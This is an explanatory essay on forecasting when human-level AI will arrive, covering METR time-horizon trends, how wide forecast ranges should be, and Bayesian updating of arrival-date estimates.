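Capability trends track what existing AI can do, so forecasters can use them without first deciding what human-level AI requires. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

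METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then ran each AI on the same tasks several times and fitted a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. A comment collected in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The gap is two and a half doublings, so a forecaster who requires 80% reliability gets a date 10 to 17 months later, depending on how fast horizons double.

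On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If horizons keep doubling at a constant pace, the number of months needed to reach a threshold is the doubling time in months multiplied by log₂(threshold in hours ÷ 3.1). The thresholds below assume 2,000 working hours per year.

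| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2029 | September 2032 |

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* found a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, and also sketched a possible return to seven months by the end of 2026.

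That slowdown has not appeared. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, using much longer tasks than before. The journalist Hamza Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week is probably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, so it can't simply replace the 3.1 hours in the table. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would reach a work-month in July 2027, a work-year in July 2028 and three work-years in January 2029.

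Forecasters often hesitate to extrapolate a trend even a short way. In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel's median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. At the slow pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours by September 2027.

### How far to trust the measurements

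The doubling time is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the difference between individual workers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the dates in the table by only about five months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one, while choosing between the two paces moves the work-year date by 28 months.

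Extending the line to 2,000 hours assumes that each future doubling of the time horizon will be about as hard as the past ones, and an error in that assumption would do more damage. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that extra length added very little difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But METR's older tasks can't confirm that future doublings will be about as hard as past ones, because they were too short to give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

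Long horizons were already hard to measure precisely before the November update. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and more often had to guess how long they would take humans. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally.

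METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The longer tasks extend the scale, but most of their human completion times are estimates, since paying people to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive. METR also added tasks that require judgment and are not marked automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, by Faisal's account, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few tasks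 of this kind to fit a trend to them yet.

Data from inside AI companies points to a larger gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 16 minutes after adjustment) and 41 times Google's (about nine minutes). The comparison is weakened because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from another index of AI capability. Critics also objected that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies and that the data might include impossible tasks. But the direction of the finding is credible, because OpenAI reports that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

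If the horizon for OpenAI's real work was 16 minutes in October 2026, it must double almost 13 times to reach a work-year. That would happen in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months, or in spring 2034 if each takes seven. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If growth stays that slow, the horizon will not reach a work-year until after spring 2034.

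### Which horizon counts as human-level

The table gives forecast dates for when AI will pass certain task lengths, but a forecaster still has to decide which length, if any, corresponds to the event of interest. Someone who thinks large projects can always be divided into month-long pieces might choose one work-month, while someone who thinks good research depends on understanding built up over years, as in a doctorate, might choose three work-years or more. Nobody has seen an AI at any of these levels, so there is no evidence to settle the choice.

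METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons why a horizon doesn't translate directly into jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, so they reflect how long a new hire or freelancer would take, not an employee who knows the project. The tasks are mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Even among METR's own tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of those close to its two-hour horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI with a one-year horizon might likewise fail every time at a large share of year-long projects.

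Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as a thermometer does, so no particular reading marks the human level. This matters less for the Automated Coder, because METR's tasks resemble that job. But a software horizon of any length is weak evidence about HLMI, which includes physical work.

### If growth is faster than exponential

The dates above assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the waiting times would be 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, and their total would never exceed 40 months, however many doublings there were. The curve would reach an infinite horizon in September 2029, which in practice would mean that task length no longer limited the AI.

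| Threshold | Constant 4-month doublings | Starting at 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One work-year | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| Three work-years | December 2029 | August 2028 |

On the accelerating curve, the time between reaching a one-month horizon and reaching a three-year horizon falls from 20 months to nine. Not knowing which horizon counts as human-level would then matter much less.

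There are two main reasons to expect this shape. Going from one-year to two-year projects may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two, since anyone who can plan and correct their own work for a year can probably do so for longer. AI may also speed up the research that lengthens horizons, and the AI Futures Project includes this feedback loop in its forecasting model.

Past data gives only limited support for faster-than-exponential growth. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A commenter in tdo's thread noted in August 2025 that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. The commenter was right to doubt that line, since METR's best reading was still only 3.1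 hours the following May. Yet the rise from GPT-5's 25 minutes is nearly three doublings in nine months, or one about every three months. Doubling times have clearly shortened since 2019, which might be the start of continuing acceleration or a single step from a slower exponential to a faster one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to a single step up in the pace of progress. It found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. If that technique caused the speed-up, the pace could settle or fall back once developers have used up its easiest gains.

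### Weighting the three methods

A forecaster can combine the three methods by averaging the chance each gives for the same year. This is better than averaging their median dates, because the base rate's median of 2097 or later would dominate the result. For human-level AI by the end of 2036, Laplace's rule gives 12%, counting ten years from 2026, and Epoch AI's default compute inputs give about 50%. Suppose the forecaster thinks the horizon trend justifies 75%, after allowing for messy work and a possible slowdown. Weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, in that order, give an overall chance of 61%, while weights of 40%, 30% and 30% give 42%. The three methods did not start from exactly the same definition of human-level AI, and the more their definitions differ, the less reliable these averages are.

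Equal weights would be hard to defend in 2026. Davidson intended his estimate as a prior for other evidence to update, and his method ignores all AI systems since 1956. A forecaster who gives it a third of the weight counts it as much as observations of what those systems can do. A small weight still makes sense, because people have been wrong before about how close AGI was, and the base rate keeps some probability on very late dates in case the trends don't continue.

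Compute models and horizon trends should get most of the weight, but they are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. Horizons grew while developers were spending more on training and improving their algorithms, and a shortage of money or chips would delay the dates from both methods.

The right balance also depends on the event. The horizon trend should get the largest share of the weight for the Automated Coder or the SAR, with a discount for judgment and messy tasks, because it measures something close to the work itself. It should get less for HLMI or FAOL, since it covers only a small part of what machines would have to do. A forecaster who gives the trend 60% of the weight for the SAR might reasonably give it 30% for HLMI, and should expect a median years later as a result.

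## Deciding how wide the range should be

Forecasters who roughly agree on a median can still disagree enormously about the range around it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
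| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' medians are just over two years apart, but their 80% intervals span about three, 23 and 43 years. They work together and developed the same forecasting model. Their ranges differ mainly at the late end, where they have the least evidence.

### Where the width comes from

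Some of the width comes from inputs that nobody has measured well. The simplest model in the August update has three: how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies today, how quickly that speed-up is growing, and how large it must be before the AI counts as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's middle values were a current speed-up of 2 times, a threshold of 20 times, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus 1. That difference must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. This takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028 under these values.

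The evidence constrains these values only loosely. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's middle values | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
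| Present speed-up of 4 times | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 times | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 times | September 2028 |

None of these changes moves the date by more than about a year. Combining the lower speed-up with the higher threshold gives August 2029. Uncertain inputs can therefore explain an interval of a few years, but not one that ends in 2070.

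Doubt about the model itself can widen the range much more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. This assumption looked too cautious eleven months later, in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at under 4%.

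Varying a model's inputs can't reveal an error in its structure, and neither can agreement between several versions of the model. In August, Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that three ways of setting the threshold for the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue, gave similar dates. But all three relied on the same model for everything else.

A vague definition of human-level AI also widens a range, but a forecaster can make the definition more precise. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which looks distinct from the valley but has no clear edge for the hikers who walk into it. If a person's range runs from 2027 to 2060 because they haven't decided whether AI must do physical work, they should make a forecast for each definition, since a single wide range would hide a question they could settle today.

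Possible slowdowns mostly extend the late end of the range. In August 2025 Greenblatt calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years if time horizons kept doubling every 170 days. He had little confidence in extrapolating that far, partly because growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of that period. (He also thought time horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially, which would bring the date forward.) A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips, could cause a much sharper slowdown.

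Companies and governments may also slow AI down on purpose. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, cites an Ars Technica report that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement. It also cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had called for a slower pace without giving details. The forecasts in the first table leave out deliberate slowdowns because they assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

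A forecaster who wants the chance of actual arrival has to add the possibility of a deliberate slowdown back in. Suppose a forecaster gives the SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Including the slowdown moves the forecast from above 50% to just below it, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

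### Ord's argument from disagreement

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts is another reason most people should hold a wide distribution.

A narrow range requires a person to believe that equally capable and informed people who disagree with them are very unlikely to be right. But when two equally good judges disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to assess all their evidence and rules of thumb. A machine-learning researcher may understand why training is getting cheaper but be a poor judge of an economist's reasons for expecting bottlenecks.

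His other reason is that many of these experts have wide distributions themselves. His main example is the overlapping 2023 curves by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for the automation of remote jobs, and he thinks a person "could do a lot worse" than to average the three. He found several other published curves that were similarly wide, each with an 80% interval of at least 50 years. They include one that Benjamin Todd drew for AGI, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adopted as close to his own view.

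Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is also wide, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years (about 2029 to 2126). He counts only AI that could also take over the world if it were misaligned, and gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years.

These figures imply a hazard rate of about 4% a year until 2031, between 6% and 7% a year from then until 2038, and less than 2% a year on average after that. The long tail therefore depends on believing that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the late 2030s, the methods that drove progress until then have probably reached their limits. Ord holds roughly this view. He thinks that if scaling up current methods hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need new conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody knows how to predict when those will come. Someone who expects steady improvement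 to continue through the 2040s could accept his median and still reject most of his tail.

### Averaging three forecasters

Ord suggests averaging experts' curves. Suppose three forecasters estimate when the same event will happen, and a reader trusts them equally. For each year, the reader averages the three forecasters' chances that it will have happened by then.

| Chance of arrival by | Early forecaster | Middle forecaster | Late forecaster | Equal-weight average |
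|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 15% | 5% | 23% |
| 2040 | 78% | 52% | 20% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 70% | 55% | 72% |

The average is much wider than the early forecaster's curve. The early forecaster's curve reaches 75% before 2040, but the average doesn't reach 75% until after 2060. The probability of arrival after 2060 is 10% for the early forecaster and 28% for the average.

The average of the forecasts gives almost the same chance as the middle forecaster by 2040 and by 2060, but a higher chance by 2030 (23% against 15%). Taking disagreement into account can therefore raise the estimated chance of early arrival as well as late arrival. Someone with a median around 2040 who ignores the early forecaster makes the same mistake as someone who ignores the late one.

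Averaging the forecasters' dates instead would give an interval only as wide as their average interval. It would leave out the disagreement between forecasters, which Ord wants to keep.

Unequal weights change the result less than one might expect. If the reader gives the early forecaster 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the chances become 34% by 2030, 61% by 2040 and 79% by 2060. The median moves to the middle or late 2030s, but the chance of arrival after 2060 is still about 1 in 5. With these numbers, the chance of arrival by 2060 reaches 90% only if the reader gives the other two forecasters no weight.

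The width of such an average reflects both the forecasters' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured both for the LEAP panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Across every question that let panellists express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within individual forecasters and 51% was between them. On one question, the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected drugs discovered with AI to account for most sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the lowest quarter expected less than 10%.

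A chart of only the experts' medians, which is how the press often presents expert opinion, therefore leaves out about half the variation. If the two shares are shares of variance, the full standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of the medians. The split may differ for arrival dates, because the questions covered quantities such as electricity use, work hours and benchmark scores. Dates for human-level AI have longer tails than most of those quantities, and experts may also disagree more about them.

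### Reasons to hold a narrower range

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord's essay, put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within 2.5 years and 50% within five. He didn't think deferring to other experts should make his forecast much later. It would widen his distribution and push back his median a little, but it would also raise the probability he gave to very early arrival, because some of the people he would defer to expect AI sooner than he does.

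This disputes less of Ord's argument than it appears to. Greenblatt still put half of his probability on dates more than five years away, and full automation of AI research could come well before transformative AI. He also accepted that there was no consensus and that the arguments for his view were not clear-cut. He and Ord disagree mostly about how much weight to give other people's views, which depends on whether those people really are peers. Someone who has spent years on the question and can identify a mistake in the case for 2060 has a reason to give that case less weight. But people on both sides believe they have found such mistakes, so the belief alone can't justify giving the other side much less weight.

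Greenblatt's position is easier to defend for someone who does this work full-time than for the policymakers and professionals who read about it. Readers who can't check his reasons have no good basis for choosing his curve over Erdil's, so an average is the sensible default for them.

The experts also rely on each other's judgment. Kokotajlo set the doubling time for coding speed-ups at five months, although Anthropic's survey data suggested about three and a half, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year, and thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Consulting each other is good practice, but it makes the group's agreement weaker evidence than it looks. If five forecasters' errors have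 a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their average is only as reliable as that of about 1.5 independent forecasters (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6)).

Copying among forecasters weakens Ord's point that so many experts draw wide curves with the same shape, since some of them may have learned that shape from one another. It also means that forecasters in one circle probably differ less than independent ones would, so an average of their curves is likely to be too narrow. The remedy is to include people from other circles and to ask each for the view they held before hearing the others. Greenblatt tries to help by stating probabilities close to those he would give without deferring to anyone, so that people who defer to him don't also adopt views he took from others.

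A range can also be too wide to be informative. An interval from 3 to 100 years rules out very little, and almost nothing that happens before 2038 could show that Ord's curve was wrong. Officials may also take such a range as permission to assume whichever date suits them. Ord replies that a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Ord is right about the mayor, but the argument works only because the mayor has a probability for next year. A wide range is useful when it comes with probabilities for particular periods, such as Ord's 1 in 5 for the next five years.

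### Whether the evidence of November 2026 justifies narrower curves

Several forecasters moved their forecasts sharply earlier after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI progress at the company had sped up considerably. The question here is whether they should also have become more certain.

It is reasonable to narrow the range somewhat for the SAR, because the evidence concerns AI research itself and people who disagree about much else now disagree less about this event. Lifland and his co-authors expect the SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also warned that when progress is accelerating, a small change in the rate of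 acceleration can shift the date a lot.

The evidence justifies less narrowing of the range for TED-AI or transformative AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with late dates usually accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research can quickly become better than experts at everything else, because it may lack data from other fields. METR's findings don't bear on that step. Suppose two people both give the SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, but one thinks TED-AI would then have a 70% chance of following within two years, and the other thinks 20%. By this route, their chances for TED-AI by the end of 2030 are 42% and 12%, and new evidence about the SAR does little to narrow that gap.

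Tadepalli also thinks that much of the acceleration may come from Anthropic giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller, and there is less reason to expect the acceleration to reinforce itself. METR acknowledges considerable uncertainty too, and says much of the evidence it found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of that informative evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

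The invented forecasters suggest roughly how much a shared range should shrink. Suppose the early forecaster now gives 85% by 2030, 93% by 2040 and 97% by 2060, and the other two don't move. The equal-weight average rises to 35%, 55% and 74%. Arrival by 2030 is now about 1.5 times as likely as before, but the probability beyond 2060 has only fallen from 28% to 26%. It falls substantially only if the late forecaster changes their mind or the reader stops trusting that forecaster.

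The AI Futures Project's model gave the observed speed-up a chance of under 4%, which is another reason for caution. A forecaster in that position should move towards earlier dates but also trust the model less. The new median may be better than the old one, but the unlikely result is no reason to narrow the interval around it.

### Checking a range

Forecasters can check whether a range is too narrow by looking at how their earlier ranges fared. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she already thought the forecast was much too conservative, and in November METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a work-week, near the top of her range. A 60% interval like hers should miss two times in five,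 so one result near the edge doesn't show that it was too narrow. But a forecaster whose results keep landing on the same side should move the range as well as widen it.

A forecaster's range should be wider than the amount their estimate shifts when they reconsider it without new evidence. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update gave his views, then moved towards slightly later dates after thinking more carefully, remarking that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". If a person's median can move by two years in an afternoon in this way, a two-year interval is too narrow. Similarly, if replacing one reasonable model with another moves the date by three to five years, the range should be comfortably wider than that.

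Forecasters can also test the end of an interval by treating it as a bet. Someone who gives the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030 should be willing to risk $900 to win $100 that it will. If the bet feels reckless, the interval ends too early, unless it feels that way because of a possible deliberate slowdown that the forecast excludes.

If a range may be too wide, the late years need the closest check. The forecaster can work out the yearly hazard rate that the range implies for the 2050s, for example, and describe what could have delayed human-level AI until then, such as a long halt in chip production, a lasting international ban or a missing scientific idea. If no such explanation seems believable, the range puts more probability on those years than the forecaster thinks they deserve. The near years need the same check. Spreading probability evenly over a century puts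 only 3% on the next three years, and a forecaster would need good reasons to go that low in December 2026.

The forecaster should also be able to name a possible event in the next two years that would noticeably change the curve. For Ord's curve, one candidate is AI that reliably chooses good research questions, since he doubts that current systems can. A person who can't name anything may have drawn a wide range without consulting the evidence.

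## Changing the estimate when evidence arrives

A forecaster who can name an event that would change their curve can also use Bayes' rule to work out beforehand how far the curve should move. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, the ratio of the chance that a hypothesis is true to the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1:4.

### Multiplying the odds

In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

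posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI progress is on a fast path and 80% that it is on a slow one. Within a year, a company reports that AI has doubled the pace of its research. The forecaster had put the chance of such a report at 30% on the fast path and 3% on the slow one, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds of the fast path rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 10/14, or about 71%. The table compares this report with other possible news.

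| News during the year | Chance on the fast path | Chance on the slow path | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a famous contest | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| AI doubles a company's research pace | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| Something astonishing on either path | 3% | 3% | 1 | 20% |
| No company reports a doubling | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 15% |

The contest adds only two points, because the forecaster expected AI to win on either path. The doubling is strong evidence even though it was unlikely on both paths, because it was much less likely on the slow one.

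The last row shows that when something doesn't happen, that can be evidence too. During 2025, Greenblatt lowered his odds of early automation, partly because the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible that year did not occur.

The two likelihoods are judgments. A second forecaster who gave the doubling a 6% chance on the slow path would have a ratio of 5 and end at 56%. Two people can therefore start from the same prior, read the same report and finish 15 points apart without either making an arithmetic error. It helps to write both likelihoods down before the news comes, since afterwards it is easy to believe one expected it all along.

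To turn the probabilities of the two paths into a forecast for a given date, the forecaster needs the chance of arrival by that date on each path. If human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 on the fast path and a 15% chance on the slow one, the overall chance was 28% before the report (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%) and is 61% after it.

The same method works on a whole curve, without any named paths. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of arrival before 2031, 40% from 2031 to 2040 and 30% later or never. Evidence then appears that was 60% likely in the first case, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. Multiplying each case's probability by the likelihood of the evidence gives 18%, 12% and 3%. Scaling these to add up to 100% gives the revised forecast of 55%, 36% and 9%.

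### When nothing arrives

When a year passes without human-level AI, the forecaster scales up the probability that is left, and how far this moves the median depends on the hazard rate. Let S(t) be the chance that AI has not arrived by time t. The median m is the date at which that chance will have halved again, so S(m) = S(t)/2. As a little time passes, S(t) shrinks by a fraction equal to the present hazard multiplied by that time. S(m) has to shrink by the same fraction, which gives a simple rule:

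years the median moves per year of waiting = hazard now ÷ hazard at the median date

Here are three curves that all have their median at the end of 2036 when seen from the end of 2026.

| Shape of the curve | Median if no arrival by the end of 2031 | Median if no arrival by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 years (hazard rises) | Mid-2037 | Autumn 2039 |
| Constant hazard of 6.7% a year | End of 2041 | End of 2046 |
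| Long tail, with a chance of 10/(10 + t) that AI has not arrived after t years (hazard falls) | End of 2046 | End of 2056 |

With a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arrival each year if it hasn't already happened, the median arrival date moves back one year for every year that passes without human-level AI. Someone who says "ten years away" in 2026 and again in 2036 may therefore have made no error, because their first forecast gave an even chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2036.

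The bell curve describes the beliefs of someone who is fairly sure of the date, so early years without AI change their estimate almost not at all. The long tail has the same form as Laplace's rule of succession, under which the median moves two years later for every year without AI. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026 lies between the bell curve and the constant hazard. Its hazard is about 10% a year at first and 15% around the median, so each year without AI would move its median about two thirds of a year later.

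The estimated hazard often falls over time because the forecaster is unsure of its true value. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a hazard of 20% a year and one of 5%. The median is then about six years away. After five years without arrival, the weight on the 20% hazard drops to 30%, because a wait that long is much more likely if the hazard is 5%. The chance of arrival in the next year falls from 12.5% to 9.5%, and the median is now eight and a half years away. Davidson's most elaborate model includes this step, reweighting several distributions by how well each fits the failure to develop AGI so far.

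Waiting without result can also lower the probability that an event will ever happen while raising the probability that it will happen next, which people find hard to grasp. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%, and after seven it is 33%. But the chance that it is in the *next* drawer rises from 10% to 17% and then to 33%, because fewer drawers remain. They gave 61 students problems about this desk and an equivalent wait for a late-night bus. None of the students produced a correct set of numbers, and only 12 recognised that the first probability falls and the second rises.

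*Hope function*, a LessWrong post by the person who transcribed the chapter, applies the idea to checking every year whether anybody has built AI. If the drawers are the years 2027 to 2034 and AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2034 falls from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it arrives in the coming year rises from 10% to 17%. A forecaster can therefore consistently become less sure that AI will arrive by 2034 and more nervous about next year.

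### Revisions that can be foreseen

Before any evidence arrives, a forecaster can list what they might see and what they would then believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name conservation of expected evidence to the rule that governs such a list. The average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the probability held today. Textbooks call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations, as LessWrong's glossary entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes. For a hypothesis H and evidence E that may or may not appear:

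P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

In the first example, the overall chance of a report that AI had doubled a company's research pace was 8.4% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3%). The forecaster's estimate therefore had an 8.4% chance of rising to 71% and a 91.6% chance of falling to 15%. The fall was much more likely but also much smaller, so the average, weighted by those chances, was still 20%. If the average had been 30%, the forecaster should have moved to 30% without waiting for the report.

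Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains that forecasters can follow this rule and still predict the direction of their next revision, although the rule is often misread as forbidding this. Carlsmith was writing about the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the same logic applies to arrival dates. He imagined someone 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 was scary smart and 10% if it wasn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. They can be 80% sure that the estimate will go up, but that isn't a reason to raise it now, because the 80% chance of an 8-point rise is balanced by a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

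The rule also implies, as Carlsmith points out, that a forecaster should see at most a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. Someone who gives TED-AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 50%. If the chance were higher, the average of their possible future estimates would be above 5%, since none of them can be below zero. Someone who expects the next generation of models to persuade them that TED-AI will probably arrive by 2030 should therefore already give an estimate above 5%.

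Carlsmith thinks he has made this mistake himself because his gut feeling lagged behind the argument. In 2021 he published a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together these implied that he expected to put the danger at only about 8% once such systems existed. When he pictured that situation, he realised he would be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

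He thinks this happens because gut feelings respond to things people can see and picture, and future AI is hard to picture. He compares it to young men who go to war knowing in the abstract that friends will die, but only take it in when they reach the trenches. In 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town, and suddenly felt more inclined to believe that he might be living in a simulation himself. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. The paper contained almost nothing he hadn't expected, so it should hardly have changed his view.

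The remedy is to imagine possible evidence in advance and ask what one would believe after seeing it. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AI will reach a time horizon of one work-month by the end of 2027. They would give the SAR a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if AI reaches that horizon in time, and 20% if it does not. Their estimate today should then be 52% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%). If they have been telling people 35%, either that figure or at least one of the three behind the 52% is wrong, and they can find out which before the 2027 result is known.

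This rule assumes that the imagined later view is the better one, which is not always true. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of someone afraid of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane but should not adopt that view beforehand. On AI, he generally trusts his future self more because he will have more data by then. I think the rule holds when the later view rests on better information, but a forecaster who expects to be swayed by the crowd should discount that view.

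A forecaster should sometimes expect their estimate to move away from what they think is true. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' risk of death is 8%. If no sign appears that the river is safe, the risk rises to 10%, although they will most likely survive. The same thing happens with the desk drawers if each stands for a year. The chance that AI arrives in 2034 starts at 10% and climbs to 33% if it has not arrived by the end of 2033, even though arrival in 2034 is less likely than not at every stage.

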